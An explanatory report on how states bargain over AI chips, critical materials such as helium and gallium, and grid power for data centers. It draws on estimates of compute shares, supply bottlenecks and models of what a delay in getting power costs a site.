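# Data Centers, Electricity and Chip Supply in Negotiations Between States

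## What do states bargain over when they negotiate about AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised processors used for artificial intelligence, the buildings that house them, and the electricity that runs and cools them. No state has all of it within its borders. American companies design most of the processors, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and developers put up the buildings wherever they can get land, power and official consent. A government that wants AI computing at home therefore usually needs another government's agreement for some part of it. Most of the bargaining is over permissions, such as a licence to ship a processor or a connection to the grid.

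An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. Compute is the amount of AI chip capacity that a state, company or site can use. Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

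### From a design to a running data center

Chips designed by Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. A chip designer's home government can require an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country. The United States requires one for advanced AI chips even when they are made across the Pacific.

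TSMC makes almost all advanced chips in its factories, or fabs, in Taiwan, where it prints circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Fabs rely on machines that very few firms can build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, names Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as the producers of the most sophisticated machines. Those governments can license or forbid their sale, which gives them a say in who makes advanced chips. China has similar control over some of the minerals used in chipmaking. The state that hosts a fab decides on its land, water and power, and can restrict exports.

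A finished processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Memory comes from separate production lines, so it needs separate export permissions. These permissions matter for Huawei's output. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Without access to foreign memory, that share could be around 1% by 2028.

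Packaging joins processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), attaches several pieces of silicon and the memory stacks to a single base. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. A new fab in another country does not end dependence on Taiwan if its chips still have to be sent there for packaging.

Manufacturers then mount the packaged chips in servers, the computers that fill a data center's racks. At this stage, states exercise control mostly through tariffs, import rules, and licences for goods in transit. Malaysia, through which many servers pass, introduced its own licensing system for advanced chips of American origin in July 2025, according to Pacific Forum's policy brief series *The Pilot*. A country that neither designs nor makes the chips can still gain the power to grant or refuse permission.

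Finally, states bargain over the data center itself. The host state, where the data center is located, controls planning consent, environmental approval and the grid connection, or at least the rules under which local authorities and utilities grant them. An operator that generates power on the site needs a permit for that too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Fast approval is valuable because a large investment depends on it. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building and equipping a data center.

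### Megawatts, training and running

Data centers are measured by the power they draw, in megawatts (a million watts) or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). According to figures in Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts by December 2025. That is about two kilowatts per chip, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. A typical nuclear power plant produces one gigawatt, and a five-gigawatt cluster would use more power than London does on average.

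Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that all data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts, and it includes streaming, banking and everything else data centers do as well as AI. The difficulty is local, because a country can have electricity to spare and still lack the substation or line to bring it to a particular site.

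Whether the electricity is for training AI models or running them also matters. In training, thousands of chips process a huge body of data in step with one another to produce a model. Running the model to answer users' requests is called inference. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the hardest kind of computing to move, because the chips must exchange results constantly and cannot tolerate delay between them. Inference is easier to move because an operator can put copies of a model in many places, though Cruzes holds that the copies must stay close to the users.

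Phillips-Robins and colleagues are less sure about that last point. They think the delay between user and server matters little for most present uses, although it may matter for self-driving cars or industrial robots. They seem right about the present. Today, some inference stays in its users' country more often because of law, since many countries require certain data to stay within their borders. Training isn't tied to its users' location in this way, so a company can choose among continents for a training site, but it can't move the site once it is built.

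### Who sits at the table

Four parties recur in these negotiations. A supplier state can grant or refuse chips, machines, minerals or electricity that others need. The host state has the data center, fab or research laboratory on its soil. The operator is the company that runs the site, and its home state may claim legal power over it abroad. The customer uses the compute, perhaps from a third country.

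If Microsoft builds a data center in Kenya, an example Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention, Kenya is the host and Microsoft the operator. The United States is both Microsoft's home state and the supplier whose licence the chips require. The customer might be a Kenyan ministry or a firm in Europe. Kenya can tax the site, inspect it and impose conditions, but it does not automatically control the models inside. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it).

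Operator and customer are often different companies, even at the top of the industry. Epoch AI reports that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use, and that the leading laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Ownership of that compute is far more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government therefore has some claim on a good deal of compute located outside the United States.

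### Where the compute is

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from a list of known AI clusters, on which Epoch AI found an American share of three-quarters and a Chinese share of 15% in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which presented the list, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world total but judged the overall distribution "broadly representative". Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems, and China publishes little about its systems.

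A newer count uses customs records, which can show where chips go after they leave Taiwan. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. In the first half of 2026 the American share of new compute was 78%, according to 何, who adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If 18% of the chips supply 10% of the compute, the average chip in China supplies about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere.

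Two methods with quite different weaknesses agree on the American share, so the three-quarters figure is more reliable than its original sample alone would justify. They agree less well on China, where the estimate falls from 15% to 10%. The change of method could explain that drop, so it does not necessarily mean that China lost ground.

The largest sites show the same imbalance. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026 were in China. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about two gigawatts of AI data centers in total by the end of 2026.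 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centers fit for advanced AI development in only 32 countries.

All these numbers go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while the figures in Liang imply about 44 million by July 2026. Growth could explain the difference, since at the 3.3-fold annual rate that Stanford HAI reports, the stock would rise from the lower figure to the higher in about ten months. A state's share can change considerably during a negotiation.

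Smuggling is the largest known gap in the counts. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Customs data can provide signs of smuggling but can't establish its scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this mismatch as a likely sign of diversion, which means passing controlled chips to a buyer or country the licence doesn't cover.

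A map of chips also doesn't show who uses them. Chinese companies can rent compute in data centers abroad. Epoch AI described this in April 2026 as generally permitted and left it out of its smuggling estimate. It also cautions that installation takes time after delivery, so some of the chips on the map are not working yet. A count of raw calculating speed understates what newer chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If the newest chips go mainly to the United States, as the trade figures suggest, its lead in running models is probably wider than its share of compute implies.

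### Sites, power and chips

Disputes over AI infrastructure concern where to build data centers, who gets electricity, or who gets chips. Each type of dispute involves different parties and different permissions.

States bargain over data center sites. Would-be hosts compete to attract operators, while people near a proposed site often object. India offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. In Chile, an environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center in February 2024 and required the assessment to account for the effects of climate change on Santiago's aquifer. Marciniak recounts that Google then withdrew the design and announced a new proposal with air cooling. The court could change an American company's plans without any control over chips because the project needed water from that aquifer.

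Data centers compete for electricity with other users of the same grid. They used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could bring that to 31% by 2034. The Irish regulator now requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In West London, where data centers had helped to use up the local grid's capacity, some housing developers were told from 2022 onward that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. These domestic disputes become a matter between states when the electricity, or the fuel used to generate it, crosses a border.

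Disputes over chips are international because the chips come from so few places. They concern scarcity as much as security. The United States requires proof, before it licenses exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Every chip made for a Chinese buyer uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for another customer, so licensing decisions also determine which buyers have to wait.

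A state can do well in one of these disputes and still be held back by another. China is short of chips, but it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that neither electricity nor land will keep it from running all the chips it is likely to make. German developers can buy chips, but they face one of Europe's most congested grids, and some are reportedly looking to Belgium instead.

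## Which materials and machines could halt AI chip production?

Making an AI chip takes hundreds of materials and machines, and most of them have several suppliers. A bottleneck is an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute. Whether the loss of a supplier would stop production or only make it more expensive depends on the largest supplier's market share, how long buyers need to find a substitute, how much stock they have, and how long it takes to build new supply.

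The supplier's share determines how much supply could be lost, and the other three facts determine how long the shortage would last. If a fab has two months' stock of a gas and needs six months to approve another source, it would go four months without the gas. With eight months' stock, it could keep running even if the lost supplier had most of the market.

A chip factory uses up gases and chemicals every day, but its machines keep working for years if serviced. A ban on selling new machines therefore limits a chipmaker's growth long before it reduces current output.

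### What the inputs do

EUV lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and it has about 90% of the wider lithography market, according to *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Japanese companies make most photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Older lithography machines, which print a chip's coarser layers, use neon in their lasers.

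Leading-edge fabs make the processor, and advanced packaging joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Heyes puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at two-thirds to just over 70%, well below its share of AI chips.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of high-purity quartz, most of which comes from around one town in North Carolina. Helium keeps wafers at a steady temperature during etching, the step that removes unwanted material.

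Gallium, germanium and the rare earths matter mostly outside the processor, which is largely silicon. Gallium compounds go into lasers for optical links and into radio and power chips. Germanium is an ingredient of the optical fibre that carries data between servers. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into wafer polish and into the magnets of lithography machines, hard drives and cooling equipment. China restricts exports of several of them, including yttrium, and the United States imports all the yttrium it uses, as *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* reports.

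The table applies the four tests. Its figures for gases and gallium come from two annual summaries by the US Geological Survey (USGS), *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Entries without figures are rough judgements.

| Input | Largest supplier's share | Time to find a substitute | Stock in hand | Time to build new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | No equivalent exists | Installed machines keep running if serviced | Many years |
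| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC (Taiwan), nearly all AI processors | A year or more, to redesign a chip for another fab | Very little | Several years |
| HBM | South Korea, about 83% of revenue | Months, among three makers | Very little | Years |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, nearly all AI chips | Many months | None, since packaging is a process | A year or more |
| Photoresist | Japan, most | Many months | Months, because it deteriorates | Years |
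| High-purity quartz | United States, most | Months to years | Months | Years |
| Helium | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | None in etching; months to approve a new source | Over a year of chipmakers' use, in caverns | 3–5 years to repair Qatar's damaged plants |
| Neon | No breakdown by country; United States, 14% | Months | Weeks to months | A few years |
| Gallium | China, 99% of primary output | None for many military chips | About nine weeks of US use | Unclear for idle plants; years for new ones |
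| Germanium | China, more than half | Depends on the use | Rarely disclosed | Years |
| Controlled rare earths | China, nearly 90% of all rare-earth processing | Years for the strongest magnets | Rarely disclosed | Years |

An interruption at Taiwan's fabs or packaging plants would stop production soonest, because buyers have almost no reserves and nobody else could produce at the same scale for a year or more. Losing ASML's machines would do lasting harm, but the effects would build slowly. The effect of losing gases or minerals depends largely on the size of existing stocks, which is the hardest of the four facts to find out.

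### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage arose because AI companies wanted more memory than the factories could make, not because of a war or export ban. HBM is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, laptops and servers. The same companies make HBM and ordinary memory, partly on the same production lines, so a wafer used for HBM can't be used for phone memory.

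Manufacturers can also move capacity from HBM to ordinary memory. SK hynix, the South Korean company that has led the HBM market, had trouble with data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, and customers were slow to approve it. Approval can delay even an experienced maker by months. The company then switched some capacity to ordinary memory for servers and mobile devices, according to an analysis by the research firm TrendForce cited in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

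AI companies and their cloud providers also buy ordinary memory in bulk. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that world DRAM revenue passed $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026. North American cloud companies had already negotiated multi-year contracts, and then ordered more server memory. Those extra orders pushed prices up, according to 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). Meanwhile, the three big makers were moving production to their most advanced processes, which left older kinds of memory scarce. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that sells the older kinds, raised its revenue by 60% in one quarter.

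HBM accounted for only about an eighth of Samsung's and SK hynix's combined DRAM revenue in the third quarter. The investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Their total DRAM revenue was about $128 billion. HBM's share of factory capacity is probably larger, because a stack takes more silicon than the same amount of ordinary memory. Still, these figures make it seem unlikely that HBM alone crowded out everything else. Cloud companies' purchases of ordinary memory seem to have mattered at least as much.

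Three companies supply nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung's share had been 21% one quarter earlier, so customers can evidently change makers fast, but moving from SK hynix to Samsung leaves them just as dependent on South Korea. What matters most to a government is the two Korean companies' combined share, which was 79% in the first quarter and 83% in the second. The bank UBS expects them to ship 80% of HBM by capacity in 2027.

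The memory shortage has been very profitable for sellers. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter and has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted...*. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Prices would rise more, 박 explains, but long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases, and phone and computer makers cannot afford to pay more. AI companies have so far been able to pay, so the shortage has hurt makers of consumer electronics without halting AI chip production.

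### Helium and the war in the Gulf

Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, by Goodin's estimate. Most of its plants extract helium from the waste stream of liquefied natural gas (LNG) production, so they stop producing it when LNG production stops. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On March 2 Iranian drones attacked Ras Laffan, the centre of Qatar's gas industry, and the state company QatarEnergy halted production of LNG and its by-products, as S&P Global reported. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out for Qatar's tankers.

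Missiles damaged Ras Laffan again on March 18 and 19. QatarEnergy said the LNG units would take three to five years to repair, and many later accounts apply that figure to all of Qatar's helium. According to The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026), the company estimated that the damage removed about 14% of Qatar's helium exports, which is less than 5% of world supply. Most of the helium shortfall occurred because ships couldn't get through the strait and the plants had nowhere to send their gas.

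Asia's chipmakers looked badly exposed to a loss of supplies from Qatar. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar, according to trade-association data cited in Slashdot's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Puts Chip Supply Chain On a Two-Week Clock*.

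Fabs also have no practical substitute for helium. They blow it onto the backs of wafers to cool them during etching, and they may etch one wafer hundreds of times. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium. Neon could also cool the wafers, but a physicist in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) estimates that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

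Yet the fabs kept running. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

Helium stocks covered the first months of the war. Chipmakers used to keep only days' worth, but they began to stockpile after the pandemic, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. Samsung and SK hynix probably had several months' supply when the war began, an expert told Fortune (2026). The market also had a surplus of about 15%, which the consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated would offset half of a 30% loss of supply. Gas companies also store helium in underground caverns. One that Linde opened in Texas in 2025 can hold over three billion cubic feet, about five months of world production.

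Chipmakers' ability to pay high prices mattered even more in the longer run. Helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so a fab can pay double without much trouble. Petroni and Orru quote a Moody's analyst in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* who sees this as the main reason for the industry's resilience, since chip companies can outbid nearly everyone else. Suppliers also put critical users first when they ration.

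Supply and demand figures support the Moody's analyst. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) puts the chip industry's share of helium demand at 10–15%, while the analyst puts it at about a quarter. Even at a quarter, the two-thirds of world supply that didn't come from Qatar was more than twice what chipmakers needed. Chipmakers had to redirect helium to Asia, and other customers had to make do with less.

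Much of the replacement helium came from the United States, whose helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). By July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026), so chipmakers had replaced one dominant supplier with another. China and Russia restricted their own exports to protect domestic supplies.

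The disruption has also lasted longer than many expected. Petroni and Orru wrote in June that the industry "didn't even blink", when Qatar was preparing to resume shipments. By October spot prices had tripled, and some suppliers were drawing helium from underground storage. Polar now says on its website that one of its three suppliers has restricted deliveries. Qatar's LNG loadings had recovered to only about half their pre-war level in November, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

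The United States has less public helium to draw on in a shortage than it once had, because it finished selling its federal helium system in 2024. In October 2026 its Energy Department listed helium as a critical material, which gives producers access to more federal finance (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Fabs have got through eight months without a large part of Qatar's supply, partly by using up reserves that will need refilling.

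### Why a market's size and a supplier's share can mislead

The United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. The world's memory makers earn that much in about ten minutes at third-quarter prices. A market this small can still be a serious bottleneck, because running out of the metal would leave manufacturers unable to finish products that may be worth thousands of times as much. Schnebele finds that gallium-based chips have no effective substitute in many military uses.

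The gallium market's small size also discourages new suppliers. Producers recover most gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and they won't mine more bauxite just to get a little more gallium. Few investors will fund a spare plant for such a small market. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016, and China now accounts for 99% of it. A shortage in a market as large as DRAM's gives rival producers far more reason to expand, as Nanya's growth suggests.

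On the other hand, gallium is cheap to stockpile because the market is small. American companies use about 19,000 kilograms a year, which would cost about $11 million at 2025 import prices. At the end of 2025 they had 3,400 kilograms in stock, enough for roughly nine weeks.

China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Schnebele estimates that, despite the ban and China's 99% share of gallium production, American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at a price about 30% higher. Reported consumption hardly changed.

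Primary producers outside China made only 9,000 kilograms of gallium that year, so much of what the United States bought must have come from China through other countries, or from scrap and older stocks. China's ban made gallium more expensive but didn't keep it out of American factories. The ban might have done more damage if China had been able to trace the metal after its first sale.

Production shares also show who makes a material now, which may differ from who could make it. Plants outside China could produce about 120,000 kilograms of gallium a year, over six times American consumption, but most of them are idle. For other minerals, China's share of world reserves in 2023 ranged from 20% to 52%, far below its share of production, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). China's lead comes more from its mines and processing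 plants than from its geology, and other countries could build their own if they had years to do so and a reason to spend the money.

War has limited neon supplies from Russia and Ukraine for years, yet Goodin puts world output at 800 million litres in both 2024 and 2025, with new gas plants opening mainly in Asia.

Gallium supply is still at risk, because idle plants take time to restart and nine weeks is a short time. China has extended the suspension of its ban only until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and its separate ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force.

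## Why does early access to electricity decide where data centers go?

A company can buy the same AI chips at much the same price for a site in Texas or in Bavaria, but how soon it can switch them on depends heavily on the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that time to power, the time from a data center project's approval to its first running chips, affects a site's value more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs do.

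Their estimate comes from a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center that a large cloud company builds on empty land and fills with Nvidia's GB200 chips. They modeled it in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimated the cost of the chips, building, cooling and electrical equipment, the yearly cost of electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, and the date the site could open.

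On the income side, they assume that the company can rent out each GB200 for $10 an hour at first, with rents falling as each generation of chips ages. They also assume that the chips are busy 70% of the time and that the company replaces them every four years. They add up twelve years of cash flow and an estimate of what the site would be worth afterwards, discounting future money by about 6% a year after inflation. For the American site, this gives a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion.

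Each country's result is the average of two cases. In one, the company runs the site on its own gas generators until a grid connection arrives. In the other, it waits for the grid.

### What a year's delay costs

The table gives the model's estimates of how much various changes would take off the value of the American site.

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
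| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |
| Price of gas turbines doubles (sites with their own power) | $168 million |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |
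| Hot climate, which makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |
| Price of natural gas doubles (sites with their own power) | $20 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues round the cost of a one-year delay to $550 million, or about 5.5% of the site's value. A six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay only because the model discounts money in whole years. The tariff figure assumes that buyers pay 60% of the tariff and sellers absorb the rest.

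A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion in income. Most of that money isn't lost, because the site still operates for twelve years. Delaying a $10 billion stream of income by one year, at a discount rate of 6%, reduces its value by about $570 million. That is so close to the model's figure that the estimate seems to reflect mainly the effect of receiving the income later.

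Real delays may well cost more. A company may already have paid for construction and labour, or be paying interest on loans, while the site earns nothing. Chips could sit in a warehouse if their delivery date is fixed and the power is late. A company that develops its own AI models also loses time against its rivals, and a weaker model attracts fewer customers. These losses are hard to quantify, but they help explain why companies are in a hurry. "Power rules everything right now," one Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

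Electricity is a fairly small expense for a data center. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $66 million, which it could earn in ten days at its opening rate of revenue. Chips and servers cost far more, making up about 70% of the upfront cost in the model and 80% in Bank of America's estimate. Because chips and servers cost about the same everywhere, cheap land and labour make little difference. Land is only about 1% of the total, and India's low building costs don't make up for its slower timelines.

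This order of importance holds for the United States, where electricity is cheap. British industrial prices are about three times as high. A rough calculation from the model's figures suggests that paying three times the American rate would make a British site worth about $880 million less than an American one, a larger loss than a year's delay would cause. Britain's electricity prices therefore seem to be at least as serious a problem as its delays.

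A large enough tax break can also matter as much as speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars, though they consider this an expensive way to attract investment. Customer demand affects a site's value more than any of these factors. A 5% increase in revenue would make the site worth about 8.5% more.

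### How long each country takes

The average project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the ten countries, the average is between two and three years. Individual projects vary much more. OpenAI's Abilene site started up its first 147 megawatts in thirteen months, while the operator Colt opened a smaller site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

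The UAE comes first in the model's ranking by value, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rise to first. India would rise from fifth to second if it finished its projects a year sooner. War in the Gulf could delay the UAE's projects by a year and a half, which would drop it to fourth.

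The ranking changes easily because sites in the leading countries are close in value. A site in the UAE is worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States, so a year's delay would more than erase the difference.

The evidence for these timelines is uneven. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used twenty large projects from an Epoch AI database. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or local permits. It often has to infer the opening date, which it sets by default at 150 days after the roof is completed. On average, sites with their own power took 13 months and sites that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and the database may over-represent fast projects.

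The UAE's figure depends largely on one unfinished site, Stargate UAE, and on Epoch AI's forecast of when its first phase will be complete, so the UAE's two-month lead over the United States means very little. The year-and-a-half gap between the United States and Germany is large enough to take seriously, even though Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States.

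*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an estimate from the property firm JLL that the average American wait for power is four years, twice the Carnegie figure. The Carnegie figure is lower partly because it includes sites with their own generators and assumes a welcoming state such as Texas. It also leaves out most of the time a developer spends choosing a site and getting permits, which is when local residents have the best chance of stopping a project. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition now threatens even high-profile American projects, and the Carnegie model could miss much of the resulting delay.

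The model also assumes that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared cloud prices, most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's prices were 23% higher. If the effect of a 5% rise in revenue scales up, a 10% difference would change a site's value by about 17%, which is several times the UAE's lead. The assumption is reasonable for computing that can run anywhere, but weaker for services that must stay in the customer's country. South Korea could be a much better place for those services than its ranking suggests.

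### Why a grid connection takes years

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that new transmission and grid connections can take years.

A developer first requests a connection and joins a queue while the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra load. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list reported waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, and five to seven in the United Kingdom. The wait is under three years in Malaysia and Italy. Some requests ahead of a developer may not be serious, because companies often apply in several places for one project. People in the industry say two-thirds of data center requests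 are dropped once developers have to pay.

If the area needs more generation, the new power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. In 2023 an American plant took an average of five years to connect, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Many of the applicants are wind and solar farms, which are smaller and more numerous than the plants the approval system was designed for.

The next obstacle is often the wait for a new transmission line. The United States built an average of 2,000 miles of new lines a year from 2012 to 2016, but only 700 a year from 2017 to 2021. A line between Indian states typically takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land can add years. South Korea has pushed back one major line to the Seoul region by eight years.

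A connection also needs transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level a site can use. Manufacturers build the large ones to order. The average wait is now 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the largest, according to a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Before the pandemic, the wait was about a year. A data center takes roughly two years to build, so a developer who orders the transformer when construction starts may still be waiting for power after the building is finished.

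Gas turbines are also scarce, for power plants that supply the grid and for data centers that generate their own electricity. Three of the main makers are GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan. GE Vernova (2025) reported orders and reservations for 62 gigawatts of gas turbines in October 2025. By August 2026 its backlog was 116 gigawatts, with deliveries scheduled into 2031, according to Jaffe (2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order. GE Vernova shipped three gigawatts in its latest quarter. At that rate it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so it will have to build much faster to keep to its schedule.

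Buyers now order turbines well before they need them. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A new developer therefore has to wait behind companies that may have ordered before they had a customer.

The United States makes turbines but imports most of its large transformers. Only one American company makes the special steel these transformers need, and it can't supply the whole market. Many critical parts come from China, a rival. A country with plenty of fuel and land can therefore still be short of grid equipment.

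The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Governments can shorten some of these delays without building anything. Texas lets new power plants connect before it has finished upgrading the lines, and tells them to cut their output when the lines are full. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the rest of the United States. The UAE can direct its state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

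Data centers can also help by using less electricity at the busiest times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could fit in 110 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their demand 1% of the time. Operators could switch to batteries or move work to another region for a few hours. Martucci finds that American developers are becoming more willing to do this because a flexible site may get connected to the grid sooner.

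### Generating electricity on site

Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity at the data center, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Most use gas turbines or gas engines. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee relied on about 460 megawatts of turbines before a grid connection let it use fewer. In the model, an American site with its own power opens a year earlier than one that waits for the grid.

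On-site gas has widened the American lead over Germany but doesn't account for all of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 30 months for an American site on the grid, which is still a year faster than the German average. Their claim that American timelines "would look more like Germany's" without on-site gas therefore seems too strong.

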